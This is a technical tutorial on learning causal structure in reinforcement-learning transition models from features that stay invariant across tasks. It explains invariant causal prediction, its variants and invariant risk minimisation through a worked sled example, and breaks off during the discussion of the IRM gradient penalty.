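# Learning Causal Structure in Transition Models from Features That Stay Invariant Across Tasks

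## Transition models, tasks and causal mechanisms

A transition model predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. For example, given a robot arm's joint angles and a motor command, it returns the joint angles a moment later, or a probability distribution over them. Such models are the core of model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that chooses actions to earn reward) tries actions in the model before trying them in the world. Recent papers often call them world models, though Kori and Russo (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that the label also covers simulators, learned state summaries and the general knowledge inside large generative models.

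Researchers usually train a transition model by minimising its prediction error on recorded data, which rewards the use of any input that lowers the error. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, give the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a wall clock. A network that predicts every variable from all the others can mispredict door A just because the clock shows a time that never occurred in training. In some of their more complex simulated environments, the accuracy of such networks fell by 60 to 90 per cent on unseen states, while a model that kept only the necessary dependencies lost little accuracy.

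Data from several tasks may help separate useful inputs from accidental ones. Any link between the clock and the door will probably differ between buildings, while the way a door swings on its hinges will mostly stay the same. Some methods therefore train on several tasks at once and keep only the predictive relations that hold in all of them, in the hope that these are causal. How reasonable that hope is depends on what "causal" means here and on how the tasks differ.

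### Mechanisms, parents and interventions

A transition model estimates $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of the next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. An agent that receives only camera images has to use its history in place of $s$, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines the model as a distribution over the next observation given the interaction history and the current action.

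None of this is causal yet. The usual language for causes is the structural causal model, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) sets out as a list of assignments, one per variable:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the causal parents (direct causes) of $X_i$, and $U_i$ is a noise term for whatever the model leaves unexplained. The noise terms are mutually independent. The function together with its noise is the mechanism of $X_i$. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which has no directed cycles. The joint distribution is then the product of the terms $P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$. There are many other ways to factorise the distribution, but this is the only one in which each factor corresponds to a mechanism.

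An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable to a constant. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise.

Consider a sled at rest on ice as a running example. Somebody pushes it with force $F$, and an unmeasured wind $h$ pushes it too, so its next velocity is $V' := F + h$. The parents of $V'$ are $F$ and $h$. A flag on the sled gives a reading $G := c \cdot h + \text{noise}$. Turning the flag by hand is a hard intervention on $G$ and does not affect $V'$. Fitting a heavier cloth is a soft intervention on $G$ because it changes $c$. Without a hard intervention, $G$ helps predict $V'$ because the wind affects both. $G$ is a spurious feature, meaning that it helps prediction through a relation that can change in other tasks.

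A neural network that predicts $V'$ from $F$ and $G$ contains no graph, but we can judge from its predictions whether it holds causal structure implicitly. If they change by the right amount when $F$ changes, and stay the same when $G$ changes with $F$ held fixed, they respect the causal relations, whether or not anyone can find a graph in the weights. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as causally correct with respect to a set of interventions if it remains accurate after any intervention in that set. Under this definition, a network can be correct for every change in the pushing and incorrect for a change of surface, so whether it holds the causal structure depends on which interventions are considered.

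If a differential equation $dx/dt = f(x)$ describes the physical mechanisms of a system, one can read each variable's causes from the equation, because the variable's next value depends on exactly the entries of $x$ that appear in its line of $f$. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* cautions that an equation that merely fits the time course may have no causal meaning, for instance because an unobserved variable drives several observed ones. Similarly, a trained network's sensitivities show which inputs it uses, but those inputs are the causes only if training has identified the mechanism.

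### Four ways in which tasks differ

An environment is a setting in which data were collected. Each environment has its own distribution, and the data are labeled by environment. A task is an environment together with a goal or a prediction target. In reinforcement learning, a standard formalism for collections of tasks is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition law, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The contextual version adds a context that stays constant during an episode. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all contexts share the same states and actions, but the transition law, the rewards and the starting states may depend on the context. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is the exclusive-or of action and context, so the same action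 in the same state is right in one context and wrong in the other.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also allows the observation function to vary and applies the scheme to driving, medical treatment and the move from simulation to real robots. For transition models, it helps to group the variations slightly differently, into goal, appearance, dynamics and behaviour.

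The mildest difference between tasks is a change of goal. Steering the sled to the right gate instead of the left changes the reward but not $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The data still change, because an agent with a different goal visits different states and takes different actions there.

Environments can differ only in appearance, for example when the camera moves or the lighting changes. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, study a family of environments that share the same hidden states, dynamics and reward but map hidden states to observations differently. Each observation still determines the hidden state behind it. The transition law holds across all the environments only when it is expressed in the right variables.

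When the dynamics change between tasks, a mechanism itself differs. For example, patients react differently to the same drug, and a car brakes differently on ice. A relation that holds in all the tasks cannot include the altered mechanism. At best, the change is confined to a few variables.

The formalism does not include behaviour, meaning the policy that chose the actions while the data were being recorded, because a context describes only the problem. Behaviour still matters a great deal for a model trained on recordings. A nervous driver and a bold one can drive the same car on the same road and produce data in which speed, braking and distance are correlated quite differently. A change in the starting states, which the survey counts as a separate variation, affects a transition model in a similar way, since it changes which inputs the data contain but not the transition law.

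Real cases mix these. In the survey's driving example the destination, the city, the light and the road surface can all change at once.

### The invariance idea and its converse

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned an old observation about causes into a method. Suppose the environments $e$ arise from interventions on any variables except the target $Y$. Then in every environment

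$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

where $S^*$ are the causal parents of $Y$, the function $g$ is always the same, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the parents. The proof for linear models takes one line: no intervention touched the assignment of $Y$, so the assignment still holds. The inputs themselves may have any distribution at all, and $Y$ may therefore look quite different from one environment to the next. What stays the same is the distribution of $Y$ given its parents. Economists have discussed this property as "autonomy" since the 1940s.

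Some later work requires a weaker form of invariance. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) require only that the mean of the target given its parents stay the same across tasks. The noise variance can differ within a finite range, because changing it does not alter the best prediction.

The argument holds only if all the parents are included. In the sled example, $F$ is the only recorded parent of $V'$, and $V'$ given $F$ is invariant only because the wind has the same distribution in every environment and the person pushing does not respond to it. On a stormier lake, the distribution of $V'$ given $F$ would change, even though the law $V' = F + h$ would stay the same.

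The converse, that a relation which holds in every training environment is causal, would be useful for learning but is not true in general. If all the environments are identical, every relation is invariant, and Peters and colleagues note that with jointly Gaussian data one can then find an invariant predictor on every subset of the inputs. It is also not enough for the environments to differ in just any way. In two sled environments with different pushes but the same flag ($c = 1$ in both), the best rule gives the flag a weight of 1/2 and has the same error in each, and no amount of data from those two environments would reveal that the weight depends on the cloth.

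*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) states separate invariance assumptions for the observed environments and for the much larger set of future ones. Getting from the first to the second requires assuming that the environments disturb the spurious relations in enough different ways and that none of them disturbs the target's own mechanism. How the data are split also matters. Comparing two random halves of one data set gives no information about stability, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the desired invariance. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), a statistical search over sets of inputs, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a representation, make these assumptions about the environments in different forms.

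### Why transitions are a special case

The standard cautionary example in this literature has a cause $X_1$, a target $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and an effect $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$. Arjovsky and colleagues set the variances of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ both to 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the variance of the noise in $X_2$ to 1 throughout. Regression on the cause alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regression on both variables gives the effect a weight of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, and gives the cause almost none. Because it relies on the effect, this second regression predicts $Y$ very well until an intervention changes $X_2$.

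A transition model cannot fall into this trap. Its inputs come before its target, so none of them can be an effect of the target. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues assume that variables at time $t$ influence the state only at time $t+1$, which leaves the current state and action as the sole candidates for parents. This makes causal discovery far easier than usual. Wang and colleagues prove that one conditional independence test settles each possible arrow, given the following:

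- the agent observes the full state, and the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action;
- no arrows run backwards in time or between variables at the same moment;
- each variable depends on its own previous value;
- the next values of different variables are independent of one another given the current state and action;
- the independences in the data are those that the causal graph implies, with no accidental cancellations.

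To test whether variable $i$ influences the next value of variable $j$, they compare two predictors, one that has the whole state and one that lacks $s^i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

If leaving out $s^i$ does not make the prediction worse, the quantity is zero and there is no arrow. In practice, an arrow is drawn when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

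The theorem does not require a second environment. Ordinary regression already estimates the mechanism when the model has the whole state, the actions are unconfounded and the data cover the states and actions of interest. For the action part, Kori and Russo give three conditions under which the conditional $P(s' \mid s, a)$ equals the interventional $P(s' \mid s, do(a))$, and without which it is only predictive. The recorded outcome of an action must be the one that setting the action from outside would have produced, every action must have some chance of occurring in every relevant state, and the actions must be randomised or at least share no unmeasured cause with the outcome once the state is known.

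So invariance across tasks is a remedy for cases in which one of these conditions fails. Such cases are common.

### Where spurious features come from in transition data

The first source is a hidden common cause, such as wind that affects both the flag reading and the next velocity. Regression gives the flag reading weight because it helps predict the next velocity, even though it does not cause it. The flag reading comes before the next velocity, so time order does not rule it out as a cause, as it would an effect of the target.

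Noisy or partial observation produces the same symptom even when no important quantity is missing. Suppose there is no wind, $V' = F$, and $F$ has variance 1. The force gauge reading and the motor's hum, measured on the same scale, each equal $F$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The best linear rule for predicting $V'$ then gives each a weight of one third, although the hum has no effect on the sled and switching to a quieter motor would make the predictions less accurate. This is normal with camera images, where no pixel is a causal variable but many pixels correlate with one.

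The behaviour policy is the third source and the most specific to transition data. Suppose the person on the ice feels the wind and pushes partly against it, so that $F = u - h/2$, where $u$ is random with variance 1 and independent of the wind. Regressing $V'$ on $F$ now gives 0.6 instead of the true effect of 1. A planner that relied on this number would push two thirds too hard. Rezende and colleagues state the general principle that any information the policy uses and the model lacks acts as a confounder.

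Their illustration is a walk in the forest, where the agent meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability and then hugs it or runs. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5 and running gives 0, so the plan "go to the forest and hug" has an expected reward of 0.25. Suppose a model receives the starting state and the two actions but not the identity of the bear, and is trained on data from an agent that mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. The model predicts a reward close to 1 for this plan, because nearly all the hugs in the data went well. If staying at home gives 0.6, the agent should stay, because even the best behaviour in the forest gives only 0.5 on average. A planner using this model would choose to go to the forest and hug instead.

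Missing coverage is a separate failure that can occur even without hidden variables. Suppose the true law is $s' = As + Ba + \text{noise}$ and the recorded policy always chose $a = Ks$. Then the data determine only the sum $A + BK$, and infinitely many pairs $(A, B)$ fit equally well, including one with $B = 0$, in which actions do nothing. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes this case for models trained on narrow behaviour, where the network can ignore the action and predict the average transition under the old policy. Large errors can remain even if the actions vary a little. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures the variance of the actions given the state, in the direction where it is smallest, and shows that the error on counterfactual actions can exceed the error on the training distribution by a factor inversely proportional to that variance.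 If the variance is 0.01, a model that predicts held-out recordings very well may have a squared error on new actions of the order of a hundred times larger.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that neither failure reduces to the other. Two worlds can produce the same recordings but differ in the effect of an action that nobody took. Even when every action was taken, two worlds can produce the same recordings but differ in an action's effect if an omitted variable influenced both action and outcome. More recordings of the same kind don't help in either case, but recordings from another task sometimes do. In the linear example, a second policy with a different $K$ may be enough to separate $A$ from $B$.

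### The sled in numbers

We return to the sled and assume the pushes are independent of the unseen wind. The wind and the noise in the flag reading both have variance 1 in both environments. In environment 1, the pushes have variance 1 and the flag has $c = 1$. In environment 2, the pushes have variance 4 and the flag is more responsive, with $c = 2$. All variables have mean zero, and both environments supply the same amount of data.

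Pooled training merges the two data sets and minimises the average squared error. Since $F$ is unrelated to wind and flag, it gets its true weight of 1. The weight of the flag is the average of $c$ divided by the average of $c^2 + 1$, that is 1.5/3.5 or 3/7. The pooled rule is therefore $\hat V' = F + \tfrac{3}{7} G$, and its error in an environment with flag constant $c$ is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{7}c\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^2$$

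where the first term is the wind that the flag fails to account for and the second is noise that the flag brings in. The rule $\hat V' = F$ leaves the whole wind unexplained and has an error of 1 whatever the flag does. A third environment, absent from training, has the flag mounted the wrong way round, so that $c = -1$.

| Rule | Environment 1 ($c=1$) | Environment 2 ($c=2$) | Flag reversed ($c=-1$) |
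|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled: $F + \tfrac{3}{7}G$ | 0.51 | 0.20 | 2.22 |

In the training environments, using $F$ alone gives an error two to five times larger than the pooled rule's, and fresh data from either environment would confirm the pooled rule's advantage. With the flag reversed, the pooled rule's error is more than twice that of ignoring the flag. But the pooled rule beats $F$ alone for every $c$ between about 0.23 and 4.4, so someone who expects only modest changes of cloth should keep it. The case for $F$ alone depends on how far future environments may differ from the training ones.

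Separate regressions in the two training environments both give $F$ a weight of 1, but they give the flag a weight of 1/2 in the first and 2/5 in the second. This difference is a warning about relying on the flag. The pooled regression gives the flag an intermediate weight of 3/7, and the difference can no longer be detected once the data are merged and the environment labels discarded.

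## Searching for variables whose predictive relation is the same in every task

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, uses a statistical test to detect disagreements like the one between the two flag weights. It handles one target at a time, such as one variable of the next state, and needs data labelled by environment and a list of candidate inputs. The user does not need a causal graph or have to know which variables changed between environments.

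### Testing every subset

The procedure has three steps:

1. For each subset of the inputs, including the empty set, test whether the regression of the target on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in every environment.
2. Discard the subsets for which the test rejects this hypothesis at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5 per cent.
3. Output the variables that all the remaining subsets have in common.

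Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The slower version leaves out one environment at a time, fits the regression on the others and checks whether its errors on the omitted environment are larger than chance would explain. The faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across environments.

With unlimited data, the four subsets of the sled's inputs give these results (environment 1 / environment 2):

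| Inputs | Weight of $F$ | Weight of $G$ | Residual variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 / 5 | rejected |
| $G$ | – | 0.5 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 4.2 | rejected |
| $F, G$ | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.2 | rejected |
| $F$ | 1 / 1 | – | 1 / 1 | accepted |

The empty set fails because the pushes vary more in environment 2, which makes the velocity vary more too. Adding the flag to $F$ lowers the error in both environments, but by different amounts and with different weights. Only $\{F\}$ passes, so the output is $F$.

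### The guarantee and its price

If $S^*$ is the set of causal parents and $\hat S$ is the output, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

$S^*$ is one of the subsets tested, so the intersection of the accepted subsets can include a variable outside $S^*$ only if the test rejects $S^*$. A valid test does this with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds whatever the results for the other subsets, so there is no need to correct for the number of tests.

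The same argument shows why the method is cautious. Wrongly keeping a subset can remove variables from the output but never add any. Small samples and similar environments make it harder to reject the wrong subsets, so they lead to short and often empty outputs. Peters and colleagues simulated linear systems in 100 settings, with 1,000 data sets for each. ICP kept the rate of false selections to the intended 5 per cent, while every rival method reached 40 per cent or more in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method designed for non-Gaussian noise.

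The guarantee depends on the invariance argument, so no environment may change the target's own mechanism or noise, and the noise must be independent of the parents. In the sled example, the wind is the noise in $V'$, so it can affect the flag but must not affect the pushing. The regression must also have the right form, which in the basic version means linear with Gaussian noise. The rule that sorts data into environments must not depend on the target or its effects.

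The last condition is easy to meet for transitions, because anything that precedes the step in time satisfies it. Sorting episodes by how they ended would violate it. When an assumption fails, the test usually rejects every subset and the output is empty. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, even if the test wrongly accepts a subset, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of the target.

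The search can also require a lot of computation, because $p$ inputs have $2^p$ subsets, about a thousand for 10 inputs and a billion for 30. It can stop early if the empty set passes, since the output is then empty regardless of the other subsets. It can also be limited to subsets below a certain size, or to a few promising inputs chosen first by an ordinary regression method. If this preselection misses a parent with probability at most $\alpha$, the guarantee weakens to $1 - 2\alpha$.

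### Which interventions the method needs

Suppose the pushes have variance 1 in both sled environments and only the flag differs. $\{F\}$ passes as before. But the velocity now has variance 2 in both environments, so the empty set also passes. The two accepted subsets share no variables, so ICP returns no causes.

If the pushes now differ and the flag stays at $c = 1$, the empty set fails, and so does $\{G\}$, with residual variances of 1.5 and 4.5. Both $\{F\}$ and $\{F, G\}$ pass, and their intersection is $\{F\}$, so ICP correctly identifies the push without any intervention on the flag.

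To identify causes, ICP therefore requires tasks in which the causes themselves vary. Changing a spurious feature helps rule out that feature, but it does not show that anything else is a cause. Tasks that differ only in appearance would be nearly useless for identifying causes, while tasks in which the agent acts with different amounts of force could be very informative.

For linear Gaussian systems, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the parents if each variable other than the target has its own intervention that changes its mean or noise. One intervention is enough when it acts on a parent that all the other parents influence directly, barring coincidences among the coefficients. If two parents have effects that cancel, and the experimenter holds each in turn at its usual average, the target's distribution may never change, in which case the empty set passes the invariance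 test and ICP identifies no parents.

Tests on real data are fewer. The most informative one in the original paper uses activity levels for 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The normal samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. The researchers checked each predicted effect against a deletion they had kept out of the training data. Six of the eight most significant predictions were correct, while the other methods got at most two of eight right and random guessing would succeed 9.2 per cent of the time. Eight predictions is a small sample, and with a looser requirement on model fit the score fell to 9 out of 21, which is still far better than chance.

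A study of 4,739 American pupils illustrates this caution. Peters and colleagues split the pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college and looked for causes of obtaining a degree. Of the 8,192 subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two attributes, test score and having a father without a college degree, had an effect distinguishable from zero across all the accepted subsets.

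### Choosing a subset for prediction instead

An empty output is honest but no use for prediction. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, keep the subset test and change the last step. Among the accepted subsets they choose the one with the lowest error on validation data, where ICP would take the intersection. The difference is easy to see on the sled:

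| What differs between environments | Accepted subsets | ICP output | Best-predicting accepted subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushes and flag | $\{F\}$ | $F$ | $\{F\}$ |
| flag only | $\emptyset$, $\{F\}$ | nothing | $\{F\}$ |
| pushes only | $\{F\}$, $\{F,G\}$ | $F$ | $\{F,G\}$ |
| nothing | all four | nothing | $\{F,G\}$ |

The two methods need different kinds of variation. The transfer method can leave out the flag only if the flag changes during training. If only the pushes change, it selects the rule $F + \tfrac{1}{2}G$, whose error rises from 0.5 in training to 2.5 when someone mounts the flag the wrong way round.

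The main assumption is that, given some subset $S^*$ of the inputs, the target has the same conditional distribution in all the training tasks and the new one. This can be tested for the training tasks but not for the new task. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no interesting result about unseen tasks is possible without such an assumption. They also assume that the relation between $S^*$ and the target is linear.

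Their main theorem is that predicting from $S^*$ alone has the smallest possible worst-case error when an adversary may choose any new task that respects the assumption. On the sled, $F$ alone has an error of 1 in every such task. The adversary can pick a sled whose flag has come loose and turns independently of the wind. Any weight on the flag then only adds noise, so every rule has an error of at least 1 on that sled. No rule can therefore have a lower worst-case error than $F$ alone.

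Few users face an adversary, so average error may matter more than worst-case error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model in which the spurious feature is an effect of the target, with a strength that varies randomly between tasks. If the strengths average zero, pooled training never has lower average error on new tasks than the invariant rule. If they have some other average, the invariant rule has lower average error once they vary enough. In a similar calculation for the sled, if future flags have $c = 1.5$ on average, as in training, the pooled rule $F + \tfrac{3}{7}G$ has the lower average error until the standard deviation of $c$ exceeds about 1.9. That is a lot of variation, and with less I would not expect the invariant rule to be worth using unless large errors are especially harmful.

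In simulations with three causal and three other inputs and 4,000 examples per task, the search performed better than pooled training. With more than five training tasks, it did as well as a regression that used the true causes.

With a few labelled examples from the new task, a learner can test the invariance assumption there and use the spurious features to improve its predictions. On the sled with the reversed flag, the best rule is $F - \tfrac{1}{2}G$, which has half the error of $F$ alone. The earlier tasks already give the weight of $F$ and the variance of the wind, so the new examples are needed mainly to learn about the flag.

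Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat estimating the regression weights for a new task as a missing-data problem. They hide the non-invariant features in the old tasks, pool the remaining data with the complete examples from the new task, and fit a single Gaussian distribution to the combined data. To fit it, they alternate between filling in the hidden values from the current estimate and re-estimating the distribution, allowing for uncertainty in the filled-in values. They then compute the new task's regression weights from the fitted covariances.

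This method has no guarantee. In simulations with 900 examples per task and the true invariant subset supplied, it usually did better than a regression fitted only to the new task's data, and when it did worse, the difference was small. An existing multi-task method did about as well. With unlimited labelled data from the new task, the old tasks are no longer useful.

### Sequential data and differential equations

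Recordings of a changing system often come without environment labels. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) uses the order of the observations instead. A subset of the inputs counts as invariant if one linear regression, with the same coefficients and noise variance, holds at every time point. The inputs' distribution may change at any time and in any way, and the method uses these changes in place of different environments. Its output has the same guarantee as that of ordinary ICP. Guessing the environments first, for example by clustering the data, and then running ordinary ICP could lose this guarantee.

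This version also allows effects within a single time step, which is an advantage for transition models. Such effects appear when measurements are too infrequent to separate cause from effect, and they violate the assumption that no arrows run between variables at the same moment. Time-series methods based on Granger causality, which test whether the past of one variable improves the prediction of another, usually miss these effects.

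Pfister and colleagues also point out that learning a whole graph is difficult because a change that helps identify one variable's causes may be a forbidden intervention when another variable is the target. For instance, making the sled heavier alters the mechanism for velocity, so data from the heavier sled cannot help find the causes of velocity, though they may help find the causes of position. If we know when each intervention happened and what it acted on, we can exclude the unsuitable data separately for each target. Without this knowledge, running ICP on every variable of the next state is risky.

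Many physical and biological systems change continuously, and their mechanisms are differential equations. Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2018), in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, assume that the rate of change of the target depends on its causes in the same way in every experiment:

$$\frac{d}{dt}Y_t = f(X_t^{S^*})$$

Their method, CausalKinetiX, scores each candidate equation by how well it carries over between experiments. It first draws a smooth curve through the target's measurements in one run. It then fits the candidate equation to the data from all the other experiments and uses it to predict the slopes in this run. A second smooth curve must have exactly these slopes at the measured times. If the equation is right, the constraint costs little. The score averages the relative increase in squared error over all $n$ runs:

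$$T(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathrm{RSS}_B^{(i)} - \mathrm{RSS}_A^{(i)}}{\mathrm{RSS}_A^{(i)}}$$

where $A$ is the free curve and $B$ the constrained one. A low score requires both a good fit and stability, so the method is less likely than ICP to end with nothing. It also ranks variables by how many of the best-scoring equations contain them. With enough data and sufficiently varied experiments, the true causes, and only they, appear in all of the top equations.

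Pfister and colleagues tried the method on a metabolic network. The data covered one target and 411 metabolites, measured at 11 time points under five experimental conditions with three biological replicates each. They narrowed the possible terms to 100 and searched all equations with three terms. They compared the method with nonlinear least squares, which minimises the error of the integrated trajectory and ignores stability.

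| Method | Error on experiments used for fitting | Error on held-out experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CausalKinetiX | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Least squares, 10 terms | 0.83 | 2.95 |
| Least squares, 3 terms | – | 3.45 |

Least squares with ten terms fitted the known experiments better but did about twice as badly on the held-out ones. Overfitting from too many terms cannot fully explain this, because the three-term version did even worse. The table somewhat understates the difficulty of predicting a new experiment, because the equation was chosen using all five experiments and only the coefficients were fitted without the held-out one. The true equation is also unknown here, so the evidence that the method finds causes comes from 500 simulations of a known chemical reaction system. In more than half of them, the method ranked all the true causes above every other variable.

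### Nonlinear relations

Most transition models are nonlinear. The definition of invariance extends easily to them, but testing it is much harder. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) compares several approaches. One fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. Performance depended heavily on the unknown causal structure, and the causes were hard to find when there were more than two. This is a serious restriction because a robot's next joint angle may well have more than two causes.

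These methods also choose among variables that somebody has already defined. Camera images don't come with a suitable list of variables, so a method has to learn the features first.

### Reducing the cost

*sHAIL-Causal* (2026) timed the exhaustive search on simulated systems with four to nine candidate variables and found that the running time roughly doubled with each added variable. A greedy search was much faster but made more errors as the number of variables grew, because it could not return to a step it had skipped. The method in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) instead caps the size of the invariant set and approximates the probabilities of the candidates. In that paper's timing comparison with 450 features, it was the only method that did not need the list cut to ten first.

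Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, replace the $2^p$ tests with $p$, one for each variable. For variable $k$, they search for the most invariant subset that leaves $k$ out. If even this subset is clearly not invariant, then every invariant subset contains $k$, and $k$ must be a cause. For two environments with equal weight on both parts, the measure of non-invariance is

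$$I(S) = \lVert \beta^{1,S} - \beta^{2,S} \rVert^2 + (\nu^{1,S} - \nu^{2,S})^2$$

where $\beta$ stands for the regression coefficients and $\nu$ for the residual variance. In the original sled example, the best subset without $F$ is $\{G\}$, with a score of $0.1^2 + 2.7^2 = 7.3$, so $F$ is a cause. The best subset without $G$ is $\{F\}$, with a score of zero, so there is no reason to include the flag.

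Each of the $p$ searches still ranges over subsets, but Zhang and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem. Standard software can then discard many subsets at once and prove that the answer is optimal, though large problems can remain slow to solve. The guarantee against false causes holds in the limit of large samples.

The new test also handles a case that the faster version of ICP gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues construct two environments in which a non-causal input has a weight of 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, but the residuals from the pooled regression have the same distribution in both. The fast test therefore accepts this input as an invariant subset. Its intersection with the true cause is empty, so ICP identifies no causes. The slower version of ICP would detect the difference in weights. In simulations with ten inputs and 500 observations per environment, the new test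 found more true causes than ICP while keeping false ones within the intended limit.

Another experiment used a computer-controlled light tunnel with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarisers and light sensors. Five of the 11 candidate inputs truly affect the target sensor. As the number of environments grew towards ten, a version of the method that looks for the best-predicting invariant subset identified the causes most accurately. The stricter test made fewer false discoveries but missed more causes. A neural-network method, which should have had an advantage because the polarisers act nonlinearly, found none of the causes.

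### Hidden common causes

In the earlier example of the person who pushes partly against the wind, $F = u - h/2$. If the variance of $u$ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, regressing $V'$ on $F$ gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.88, so the test rejects $\{F\}$. It also rejects the other three subsets. ICP identifies no false causes, but it fails to find the one recorded cause.

*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) distinguishes hidden variables that affect both the input and the target from hidden variables that lie on the path between them. Both kinds can disturb the invariance test.

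One remedy, proposed by Peters and colleagues, is to drop the requirement that $Y - X\gamma$ be independent of $X$ and look only for coefficients $\gamma$ that give it the same distribution in every environment. In the sled example, $V' - F$ is the wind, which has the same distribution in both environments. However, ordinary regression no longer finds the right $\gamma$, and trying a grid of values takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

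The causal effect is easy to calculate under a stricter assumption about the interventions. Zhang and colleagues extend their method with a condition from an earlier estimator, Causal Dantzig. The condition is that the covariance between each input and $Y - X\beta$ is the same in every environment. For the push, the covariance of $F$ with $V'$ rises from 0.75 to 3.75 between the two environments, and the variance of $F$ rises from 1.25 to 4.25. The wind contributes the same amount to the covariance in both environments, so it cancels out of the difference. Dividing the increase in covariance by the increase in variance gives $3/3 = 1$, the true effect of the push.

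This works only if the environments change the noise in the inputs and leave all the coefficients unchanged. A new cloth changes the flag's coefficient, so adding $G$ to the inputs would break the method. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to compute a probability distribution for each causal coefficient, which helps judge whether the coefficient is zero.

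## Training a representation with an invariance penalty

Subset search needs inputs that are already meaningful variables, like the push $F$ and the flag reading $G$. A camera above the ice records thousands of pixel values instead. Even a 64 by 64 image has $2^{4096}$ subsets of pixels, too many to search. The bigger problem is that the sled moves across the frame, so a pixel that shows the flag in one image shows bare ice in the next, and no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the next velocity. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, therefore learns features from the pixels and applies the invariance requirement to those features.

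### One final predictor for every environment

IRM divides a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total error, on the condition that no other final predictor on the same features has a lower error in any of the environments:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \leq R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } w' \text{ and } e$$

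Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, and $w'$ stands for any alternative final predictor. With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best prediction is the mean of the target given the features. The condition then requires this mean to be the same in every environment, at least for feature values that occur in all of them.

If the sled's representation keeps both $F$ and $G$, the best final weights are (1, 1/2) in environment 1 and (1, 2/5) in environment 2, so no single $w$ is optimal in both. If it keeps only $F$, the weight 1 is optimal in both. The objective includes the error term because a representation that discards everything can also meet the condition.

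IRM compares only means, so it keeps the push when the wind is stronger in some environments than in others, whereas ICP would reject the push.

### From the objective to a gradient penalty

The objective has two levels because checking each constraint means solving another minimisation. Neural network training needs a single smooth loss, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty on how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment, and show that the obvious measure of this distance does not work.

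That measure is $\lVert w - w^e \rVert^2$, where $w^e$ is the least-squares predictor for environment $e$. In the sled example, let the representation be $\Phi = (F, \varepsilon G)$, where $\varepsilon$ scales the flag, and let the final predictor be $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the flag. The best weight on the second feature is $1/(2\varepsilon)$ in environment 1 and $2/(5\varepsilon)$ in environment 2, because regression compensates for the small scale. The penalty therefore grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, but drops to its minimum at exactly zero. Because the penalty shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows, gradient descent would amplify the flag.

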